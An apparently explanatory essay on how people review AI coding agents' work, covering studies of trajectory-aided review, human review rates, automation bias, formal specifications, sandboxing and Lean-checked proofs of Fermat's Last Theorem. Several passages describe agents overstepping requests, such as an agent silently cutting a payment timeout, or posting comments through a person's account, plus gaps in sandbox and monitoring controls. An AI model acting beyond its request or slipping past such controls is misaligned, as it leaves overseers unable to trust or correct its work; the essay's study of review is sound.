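People may not look at the extra information unless they have a question about the code. Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo (2026), in *Choose Your Own Adventure*, tested EvoGraph, an editor extension that can show who or what wrote each piece of code and which prompt it came from. The 20 participants preferred EvoGraph to an ordinary chat interface but made little use of this feature. The researchers suggest that the tasks were too short and that AI had written most of the code anyway. The participants were also building their own programs, so they already knew what they had asked for. In earlier interviews,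 developers disagreed about whether a reviewer should see such a history. One thought it would show which sections needed a closer look, while another didn't care how the author had prompted the AI as long as the code worked and looked good.

### Giving the trajectory to a reviewer

Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, measured whether trajectories help reviewers find faults, using language models as the reviewers. Three combinations of model and coding tool each attempted 113 programming tasks, which gave 339 implementations. A model then compared each one with the task's hidden reference solution and wrote comments on the problems it found, 882 in all. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the implementations in two different review tools, without seeing the solutions or these comments. The main measure was:

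*recall = reference comments that the reviewer also raised / all reference comments*

All reviewers had the diff and the repository. The table shows what else they had, with recall averaged over the six combinations of coding setup and review tool:

| Additional material | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments explaining a failed task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.03% | 22.90% |
| Full trajectory | 25.87% | not reported |
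| Request and agent's messages only | 29.03% | 30.81% |
| Trajectory, with the reviewer first selecting useful evidence | 27.83% | 31.65% |
| Trajectory, consulted only after reading the code | 27.08% | 32.49% |
| Evidence-linked map of the trajectory | 30.35% | 40.40% |

The full trajectory helped in four combinations and slightly reduced recall in the other two. Luo and colleagues checked what the reviewers had opened and found that they saw only about 10% of the trajectory's text. Reviewers did better with only the messages, without tool calls or results, than with the full trajectory.

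#### How the map works

1. Before looking at the code, a coordinating model goes through the trajectory and extracts the requirements from the request.
2. It lists facts and questions, cites the event behind each one, and keeps observations separate from interpretations.
3. For each important question, it names a place in the code, a case that might go wrong and a specific check.
4. The reviewer follows these leads in the code, with at most ten targeted checks. Nobody can change the map at this stage.
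5. A separate pass through the code looks for problems that the map didn't suggest.

The median map had eight questions. Almost all the questions cited something that happened after the original request, so the maps did more than restate the task.

One example comes from FastAPI, a framework for building web services. Its routers, which are groups of web addresses, can sit inside one another. The agent had to add a setting that makes a service answer OPTIONS requests automatically. These ask what a given address allows. The setting can be on, off or unspecified, and a router that leaves it unspecified should follow the router around it. The agent's first attempt failed a test about which setting takes priority. It corrected the code, and all 11 tests in its chosen set passed. In simplified form, the map then contained this entry:

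```
evidence        routers copy each other's routes; the agent had
                to correct its priority rule
question        does the rule still work once routes are copied?
place to look   include_router
possible fault  one inner router inside two outer routers with
                opposite settings
check           send requests through both
```

The reviewer tried a simpler case, with one router inside another and the setting switched on only at the outermost level. The service should have answered the request, but it refused. While copying the inner route, the code had changed "unspecified" to "off", so the outer "on" no longer had any effect. The line responsible was in the diff, but the trajectory also showed that the agent had already got this rule wrong once, which made the rule a good place to look.

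#### What else could explain the gain

The diff-only reviewers never saw the original request. In the web shop, they couldn't know that nobody had asked for a shorter timeout, or whether the limit should be "above 100" or "at least 100". Some of the gain over diff-only review may therefore come from the request, which every other version included. No version gave reviewers only the diff and the request, which would have tested this.

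Both the map and the full trajectory included the request, so the request can't explain why the map was 4.48 percentage points ahead. Reviews with the map also took longer and cost more than reviews with the diff alone. The median time was 3.2 to 7.1 minutes, depending on the combination, compared with 1.9 to 2.4, and the median cost was $1.13 to $2.06, compared with $0.36 to $0.56. Some of the map's advantage may come from this extra effort. However, the messages-only version cost $0.45 to $0.60, and its average recall matched the map's when Luo and colleagues repeated one combination three times.

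The reference comments are synthetic, so some may describe a different design rather than a fault. Luo and colleagues tested their method on 100 human-written pull requests and recovered about 81% of the 126 comments human reviewers had made. But that test was easier than the main study, because the model could compare the first version of each pull request with the merged version, which had presumably changed in response to those comments. In the main study, the model compared the agent's code with a separately written solution.

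The rise from 22.90% to 40.40% is the most impressive result, but it rests on only 51 comments. Each coding setup has an average of 17, so one comment changes the recall of a single combination by about 6 points. The researchers also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong. A human reviewer who had to investigate several false alarms for each real fault might soon ignore the map. The study is good evidence that trajectories contain useful leads, but it doesn't show how much people would gain from them.

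The map also can't replace the diff. In every combination, reviewers who had only the diff caught some problems that reviewers with the map missed. In one combination, both groups found the same 71 reference comments, reviewers with the map found another 58, and diff-only reviewers found another 28.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

Many pull requests never get a recorded human review, with or without a trajectory. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests by agents and people in the same public repositories:

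| | Opened by agents | Opened by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| With a recorded review | 71.08% | 65.48% |
| With some recorded human involvement | 30.1% | 30.8% |
| Reviewed by people only, as a share of reviewed ones | 8.08% | 25.21% |
| Reviewed by agents only, as a share of reviewed ones | 57.63% | 52.93% |
| Reviewed by both, as a share of reviewed ones | 34.29% | 21.86% |

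People were involved about equally often in agents' pull requests and in people's, so the 8.08% does not mean that they had largely stopped reviewing agents' work. The main difference was that 25.9% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with 1.6% on people's.

These figures don't show how many changes somebody read. Duma and colleagues couldn't count silent approvals, and they counted a comment saying only "looks good" as human review. They would also have counted a comment that an agent posted through a person's account, which Manji's agents were able to do.

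Other field studies disagree about whether AI-written changes get less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. By June 2026, human comments per line had fallen for all changes, to 36% of their early 2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. But *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) found that, at one company, AI-written changes were no less likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more human comments. It compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for their size. Company policy may affect review more than who or what wrote the code.

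### How the Claude Code team rations attention

Some companies now decide in advance which code changes a person should review. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, describes the process at the Anthropic team whose coding agent writes about 90% of its own code. Before a pull request opens, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. After that, more automated tests run, several agents search for bugs in parallel, and the change gets a separate security review. An unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then estimates the risk and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve the change, although changes to some parts of the code always need a person's approval.

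The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without more reverts (changes undone after merging) or incidents. From June to September, merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. These figures suggest that the process as a whole could handle more changes without more visible failures. They don't show that reducing human review was harmless, because several parts of the process may have changed in those months.

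Agents also do much of the follow-up. According to Osmani's *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* (2026), by the time the author gets back, an agent on the team may have fixed a problem that a reviewer found. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If the author is the only person involved, and agents have both raised and resolved the comments, then possibly nobody outside the original conversation has checked that the request was right.

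*58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, from the cloud company Vercel, tests the effect of skipping human review more directly. It reports that none of the 671 low-risk changes merged without human review was reverted, compared with two of 513 similar changes that people did review. The difference could easily be chance, but the result is reasonable evidence that few such changes cause obvious trouble. One change did cause an incident during the experiment, but the classifier had rated it high-risk, and a person had reviewed and approved it.

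A count of reverts includes only the faults that somebody notices and traces to a change. If the shop's 10-second timeout made a few slow payments fail each day, those customers might leave without complaining. Nobody would then revert the change, and it would look like a success. A team that uses reverts to decide how much review it needs should also check a sample of the changes that nobody read.

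### Habit and first impressions

A person whose approval is required may still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of this in 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth to the last, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

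Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation. If reviewers had simply learned that agents' code was good, they argue, they would have approved more of it but inspected it just as closely. But comments don't directly measure inspection, since a reviewer who reads every line and finds fewer faults also writes fewer comments. The agents were updated during those months, and the researchers had no measure of code quality, so their data can't separate growing carelessness from justified trust. To tell them apart, a team could occasionally plant a known fault in an agent's change and see whether reviewers still find it.

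Extra information could also make a review worse through anchoring, in which the first thing a person learns influences her later judgement too much. A reviewer who starts with the agent's confident explanation might read the code as if the explanation were true. Khojah and colleagues' experiment came close to testing this, since seven participants read the prompt first to learn what the code did, but it didn't measure whether they missed more faults.

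Luo and colleagues' results offer an indirect test with model reviewers. If explanations anchored these reviewers, those that read the code before the trajectory should have done better than those that first selected evidence from the trajectory. The reviewers that read the code first had slightly lower recall over all comments (27.08% against 27.83%) and slightly higher recall on comments about failed tasks (32.49% against 31.65%). This shows no clear sign of anchoring, but the two methods differed in more than reading order, and people may not behave like models.

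Even a wrong explanation can help a reviewer, because it can show them what to test. In another of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent working on a Python library wrote that its new conversion method would still respect users' custom rules. The reviewer registered a rule that should always produce the number 999, ran the new method and got 1. A reviewer who accepted the agent's claim without testing it would have approved the faulty code.

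### Choosing what to show

The evidence favours providing a small, well-chosen part of the record over providing all of it. In Luo and colleagues' study, every selective or structured way of using the trajectory had higher average recall than providing the whole trajectory. VibeTrace's experienced users went straight to the steps they needed, and some of the eye-tracking participants made practical use of a one-line prompt. Zhou and colleagues' experiments on circuit repair support the same conclusion, but more weakly.

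Whoever selects the evidence can leave something out, as an agent can in its pull-request description. The map reduces this risk because a model on the reviewing side builds it from the full trajectory and cites the event behind each question. A team therefore needs to keep the full record, even if reviewers rarely open it, so that they can check whether an extract is fair.

The most useful extract ends with something the reviewer can check outside the trajectory. Suppose the log shows that the agent had waited 30 seconds for a payment test to finish and then changed the setting. An entry for the shop could be:

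```
evidence        a payment test took 30 seconds; the agent then
                cut the timeout to 10
question        do real payments ever take longer than 10 seconds?
place to look   settings.toml
check           last month's payment times
```

The reviewer can answer the question from the shop's payment data without working out the agent's motive or reading the rest of the run. If some payments do take longer, she can show the figures to the people who run payments.

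## Whether these lessons carry over to AI agents

People designed the steps of compilers, chip design tools and databases and can describe how they work. Someone could reasonably doubt that review methods built for such pipelines will work for agents. The case against has four premises:

1. In older pipelines, the source fixes what the output should do. An instruction to an agent doesn't.
2. The steps of older pipelines follow known rules, which can pass a trace link from input to output. A language model's steps don't.
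3. In older pipelines, the machinery makes the links. An agent's account of its own work is testimony.
4. The output of an older pipeline has a boundary. An agent's actions may not.

If all four claims hold, a reviewer can't use the older methods to show that an agent did what was expected and nothing else. Each claim is partly true, but compares real agents with an idealised compiler.

### What an instruction leaves open

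*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the code could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or remove every repeated number and return 1, 3, 4. A language model typically writes code for the first reading, although the request fits both.

Older sources leave things open too. C doesn't define what happens when a signed integer overflows, a hardware description doesn't specify a wire's delay, and aircraft developers start from requirements written in English. But the C standard states which cases it leaves undefined, so a compiler developer can look up whether a result is allowed. Nobody has a list of what "reject orders above 100 units" leaves undecided. The premise therefore rules out an equivalence check against the instruction, but not requirements tracing, which engineers developed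 for sources in ordinary language.

### Is English the new source code?

Some programmers think the comparison with compilers is closer than this. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that the hottest new programming language was English. He later coined "vibe coding" for describing what you want, accepting the generated code with little or no review, and forgetting "that the code even exists". Sean Grove of OpenAI argued in a 2025 talk, *The New Code*, that keeping generated code and discarding the prompt is like shredding the source and saving the compiled program. On this view, the model is a compiler, and people will eventually read its code about as rarely as they read machine code.

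In the 1970s, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued against programming in natural language. He thought the narrowness of formal languages was useful because it rules out nonsense that people can hardly avoid in ordinary speech. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit organise AI coding around written requirements. This helps with traceability, but Lahiri objects that no program can check code against requirements in plain English.

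The unpredictability of models, which critics often mention, matters less than it seems to, because a model that always produced the same code would make the same choice about duplicates every time, right or wrong. With a compiler, a programmer can also use the language definition to determine whether a given output is wrong.

If Mara changes 100 to 200 in the web shop's code and recompiles it, only the limit changes. If she changes the number in the instructions and has an agent rewrite the whole shop, the payment timeout might change too, because the instructions never specified one. Teams avoid this by keeping the code and having agents edit it. As long as they do, the code remains the source for everything the prompts left out. Grove is still right that they should keep the prompts, because those may be the only record of what somebody wanted.

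### Lost links, testimony and boundaries

Nobody can trace an instruction through a language model the way LLVM's developers trace a line number through a compiler pass. But optimising compilers also lose many of the links between source and output, and translation validation works without any. Because the model edits files only by calling tools, Git AI can still link a line to the call that produced it.

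A team can create further links by dividing the work into pieces with permanent names. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how the company's agents translated a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry into about 16 million lines for the proof assistant Lean. The book's passages already had permanent four-character tags, and every Lean declaration now links back to the text through these tags. A mathematician can find the passage behind a declaration but still has to judge whether the two mean the same thing. There is still no link to the model's reasons, such as why it wrote 10 instead of 30.

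The premise about testimony applies to those reasons but not to the agent's actions, which the tools can log. It also overstates how reliable older pipelines are. People fill in requirements matrices and write LLVM's tag-handling code by hand, and both can contain errors. Reviewers could rely on these links only as far as somebody had checked them against something else.

A compiler outputs a file because somebody designed it to. A build script can also download programs or delete files, so careful teams isolate their builds, and they can isolate agents too. But isolation can't contain a task meant to affect something elsewhere, such as paying a supplier, because the consequences continue in systems the team can't inspect.

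### Putting a checkable specification in between

One reply is to put a formal specification between the request and the code. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) describes the idea with sets of programs. Write *U* for the programs the user would accept and *P(s)* for those that satisfy a specification *s*. If *s* captures a good description of what the user wants, then:

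*U ⊆ P(s)*

A program that fails the specification is then certainly wrong, but one that passes may also be wrong. For example, if *s* requires the shop to refuse exactly the orders above 100 units, the agent's change satisfies it even with the shorter payment timeout.

Lahiri calls the translation of a user's wishes into checkable specifications intent formalization. The specifications range from a few tests to complete descriptions in a formal language. He proposes measuring their quality with examples of right and wrong results. A sound specification accepts the right ones, and a complete one rejects the wrong ones. Here are two possible rules for the shop:

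| Result | "If the shop refuses an order, it is above 100" | "The shop refuses an order exactly when it is above 100" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units, accepted (right) | passes | passes |
| 101 units, refused (right) | passes | passes |
| 100 units, refused (wrong) | fails | fails |
| 101 units, accepted (wrong) | passes | fails |

Both rules are sound on these examples, but the one-way rule catches only half of the wrong results. A shop that never refused anything would satisfy it. Lahiri reports the same mistake in a specification GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had rated the specification strong, but a program that always returned an empty list would have satisfied it.

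Some results are promising. The tool TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their results differ, and prompts the user to pick the right result. For the order limit, the prompt might well be about an order for exactly 100 units. In a 2024 study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of correct judgements about AI-written code from 40% to 84%. VeriStruct, from 2026, proved correct nearly all the functions in 11 modules for data structures such as linked lists and hash maps.

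However, these tasks were mostly small and self-contained. Another experiment used real bugs in large Java projects, and conditions written by language models caught one in eight. Lahiri lists side effects, shared state and changes to existing code as open problems, and a web shop has all three. Only the user can confirm that a specification matches what she wanted, but checking it is still an improvement if she can read it faster than the code. Her team may not need a complete specification. *Code Review After Code Gets Cheap* (Eisele, 2026) asks for enough specification to make correctness checkable. For the order limit, that could be a handful of examples around 100.

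### Reviewing a script instead of a run

An agent could also write a script or plan for a person to review, and leave an ordinary tool to carry it out. Suppose the shop wants to raise the price of every lamp by 5%. An agent could make several hundred separate edits, or it could write this:

```sql
UPDATE products
SET price = round(price * 1.05, 2)
WHERE category = 'lamp';
```

Before the script runs, the reviewer can see that it changes only prices, and she can list the affected products by running its condition as a query. Once she approves it, the database executes it by known rules without involving the model, so the methods for data provenance apply again. She still has to notice errors in the product data, such as floor lamps filed under "furniture".

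The system 3DGen (2025) applies a similar approach to programs that read network messages, where a small mistake can let an attacker in. AI agents translate the official description of a message format into a small formal language called 3D. A separate tool, EverParse, then compiles the 3D description into C or Rust code that provably matches it. Lahiri reports that 3DGen has produced verified programs for 20 standard network formats. A reviewer can check the agents' work by comparing the 3D description with the official one, without reading the generated code.

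For this to work, the tool must run exactly what the person reviewed, as Terraform does when it applies a saved plan. If the agent writes its plan in English and then carries it out itself, the model has to interpret the plan again. The plan's language matters too, because a Python script that changes prices could also e-mail every customer, while a specification written in 3D describes only a data format. Many tasks can't be scripted in advance. For example, an agent looking for the cause of slow payments has to choose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

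### Limits where the agent meets its tools

The remaining response is to control and record what the agent can reach. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, quotes Anthropic's description of its approach, which combines isolated environments, limits on file access and controls on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic gives the example of credentials that never enter the isolated environment and so can't leak from it, whether because of a user, an attacker or the model. If the shop's agent has no payment credentials, the reviewer doesn't need to ask it whether it charged a card.

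Such boundaries can have gaps. Willison mentions one Anthropic had missed, which let data out through a file service at one of the company's own web addresses. A rule that permits traffic to an address permits everything the service there accepts. An agent can also do harm with a permitted action. If it may edit `settings.toml`, it can set the timeout to any value, and the log will record that value even if it is wrong.

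Some systems also track where untrusted data goes, an approach included in Wang and colleagues' survey. A payment tool could, for instance, refuse an account number that came from an unknown website. But a tracker can't see how the model uses what it reads, so once the model has read the website, the tracker has to mark almost everything the model writes as untrusted or risk missing some untrusted data.

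### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

Mathematics provides the clearest case of people accepting a huge amount of agents' work without reading most of it. Fermat's Last Theorem is a claim from about 1637 that Andrew Wiles finally proved in the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof. Dozens of Claude agents had written it in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line goal. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, reproduces the final statement. In ordinary notation, for whole numbers, it is:

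*if n ≥ 3 and a, b, c > 0, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ*

The agents' early attempts failed because they lost track of the project. They succeeded with a platform called Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, describes it as a tree of statements linked by proofs. Each statement has its own card, and the proof on a card may assume the statements on the cards below it. Agents can therefore work on many cards at once, and the platform checks each card separately.

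Separate checks aren't enough, though. If card A assumed B and card B assumed A, both would pass and neither would be proved. On the night the last card closed, a Claude agent told the team that the honest description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team and outside mathematicians then checked the proof in several ways:

1. The team recompiled all 29,511 cards outside the platform.
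2. They built the whole tree as a single project. The build would have failed if any proof had contained a placeholder, or if the theorem had relied on anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms, the assumptions it accepts without proof.
3. A program called comparator matched the statement against a separate reference file and ran the whole proof through Lean's kernel, its small core program, from the beginning.
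4. A second kernel, written independently in another programming language, accepted every declaration.
5. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a human effort to formalise the same theorem, compiled the code and ran comparator himself, as he reports in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard also had an agent pick out every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it found, and they defined a harmless convenience.

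#### How a false proof could pass

The reader's part is short, but she can't skip it. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard shows a version of Fermat's statement that looks right but doesn't require *a*, *b* and *c* to be positive. It is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Definitions can also mislead. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), a mathematician jokingly redefined powers so that every power equals 1. Fermat's formula then becomes 1 + 1 ≠ 1, which is trivial to prove, although the statement looks unchanged. Comparator guards against this trick because its reference file takes its definitions only from Mathlib, a mathematics library that Lean's users have carefully reviewed.

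A proof can also depend on something it shouldn't. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines that Lean marked as correct. They exploit a text-splitting function that gave one answer by its logical definition and another when compiled. A contradiction like that can prove anything. The fault was outside the kernel, and Lean's command for listing a theorem's axioms exposed it by showing a fourth axiom, which assumes the compiler is correct. Like a list of orphans, the command's output names everything the proof assumes without proving. Kernels can also have bugs, and Buzzard mentions a recent one in Lean, so the second kernel was a sensible precaution.

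A checker can't detect that a result was never stated. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of these cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but someone who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume so. A different project, listed in Lean's package catalogue Reservoir, is formalising three textbooks. The team warns that having no unfinished proofs doesn't mean the books are done, and it went through all 775 numbered results one by one to look for gaps, which in a requirements matrix would be unmet sources.

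### The classification of finite simple groups

A reader of Fermat's theorem needs few definitions beyond addition and powers, but the classification of finite simple groups requires far more. A finite group is a system of symmetries, and the simple groups are the building blocks of all the others. The theorem shows that every finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a Lean version of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

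Formalizing the classification of finite simple groups in Lean turned up 34 noteworthy problems in the published record, besides many small ones. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) explains that one faulty argument had to be replaced with a different one. Checking that the Lean version matched the published proof would have preserved the fault. Lean instead checks whether the proof establishes the statement, so errors in the source text's argument don't matter.

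The statement is in Tau Ceti, a library that AI contributors write following plans that people review, according to Lean FRO's *Tau Ceti*. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the statement means, and he hasn't met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that those definitions are right.

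That evidence rules out only one kind of error. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and no valid proof of it could exist. But a definition so loose that it admitted extra groups would only make the claim easier to prove, like the one-way rule for the shop. Until somebody reads the 5,600 lines, the proof is complete but people have not fully reviewed the statement it proves. Reading them is realistic, since there is roughly one line for every 7,700 in the proof.

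### What ordinary software lacks

Ordinary software rarely has a statement so much shorter than the work it governs. Lahiri's function for removing duplicates has one line of working code, and the formal condition for checking it has two. A complete specification of the shop might be as long as its code, in which case the reviewer would gain little by reading it instead. Mathematicians also share carefully reviewed definitions of powers and whole numbers, but no shared library defines what counts as a "unit" when the shop sells lamps in packs of four.

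Extra material in a finished proof is harmless. The agents proved about 30,300 theorems for Fermat's Last Theorem and used about 29,500, and the other 800 don't affect the proof. A reviewer checking for unwanted additions therefore only has to confirm that the proof relies on nothing beyond a short list of axioms. That check isn't enough for the shop, where one unrequested line of code can make payments fail. Running the code behind a proof also carries some risk, and Buzzard compiled it in an isolated environment because code from an AI could in theory delete his files.

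Any valid proof is enough if the only question is whether a theorem is true. Buzzard was already 99.9% sure of Fermat's theorem, so he learned almost nothing about mathematics from the new proof, though he learned a great deal about what agents can now formalise. Software has to be fast, safe and possible to change as well as correct. By Claude's own account, the Fermat proof is unreadable as mathematics, and one update of Lean and Mathlib changed 26% of its proof files. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a badly managed rush to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. A company that accepted the code for its shop because of a proof alone could end up with a correct program that nobody can maintain.

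Finally, a theorem doesn't depend on events, but whether 10 seconds is long enough for a payment depends on banks and customers, and the answer may change next month. Programs that read a fixed message format, translate code or sort a list are much closer to mathematics, and those are the areas where verified code already exists.

### Lesson by lesson

| Lesson from older pipelines | For AI agents | Reason or change needed |
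|---|---|---|
| Record where each piece of output came from | Carries over | The editing tool can record which call changed which line |
| Attach late results to the readable text | Carries over with changes | A failed test can point to the code and the prompt, but editing the prompt may change other things too |
| Follow known rules from a result back to its inputs | Does not, inside the model | Reviewers have to remove inputs and run the agent again, several times |
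| Check mechanically that output and source mean the same | Does not, for an instruction in English | It works once a person has accepted a formal specification |
| Account for every piece of output | Carries over with changes | The team first has to limit what the agent can reach, or the list of effects is incomplete |
| Show that the version reviewed is the version used | Carries over | Hashes work the same way whoever wrote the files |
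| Record what people wanted and why | Carries over with changes | Prompts preserve only what somebody typed |
| Prefer independent records to the worker's account | Carries over | Tools can log actions without the agent's help, but not its reasons |
| Record who accepted the result | Carries over with changes | The approval has to come through an account that agents can't use |
| Trust the translator and stop reading its output | Does not, in general | English has no definition that settles which output is wrong; proofs with a reviewed statement are an exception |
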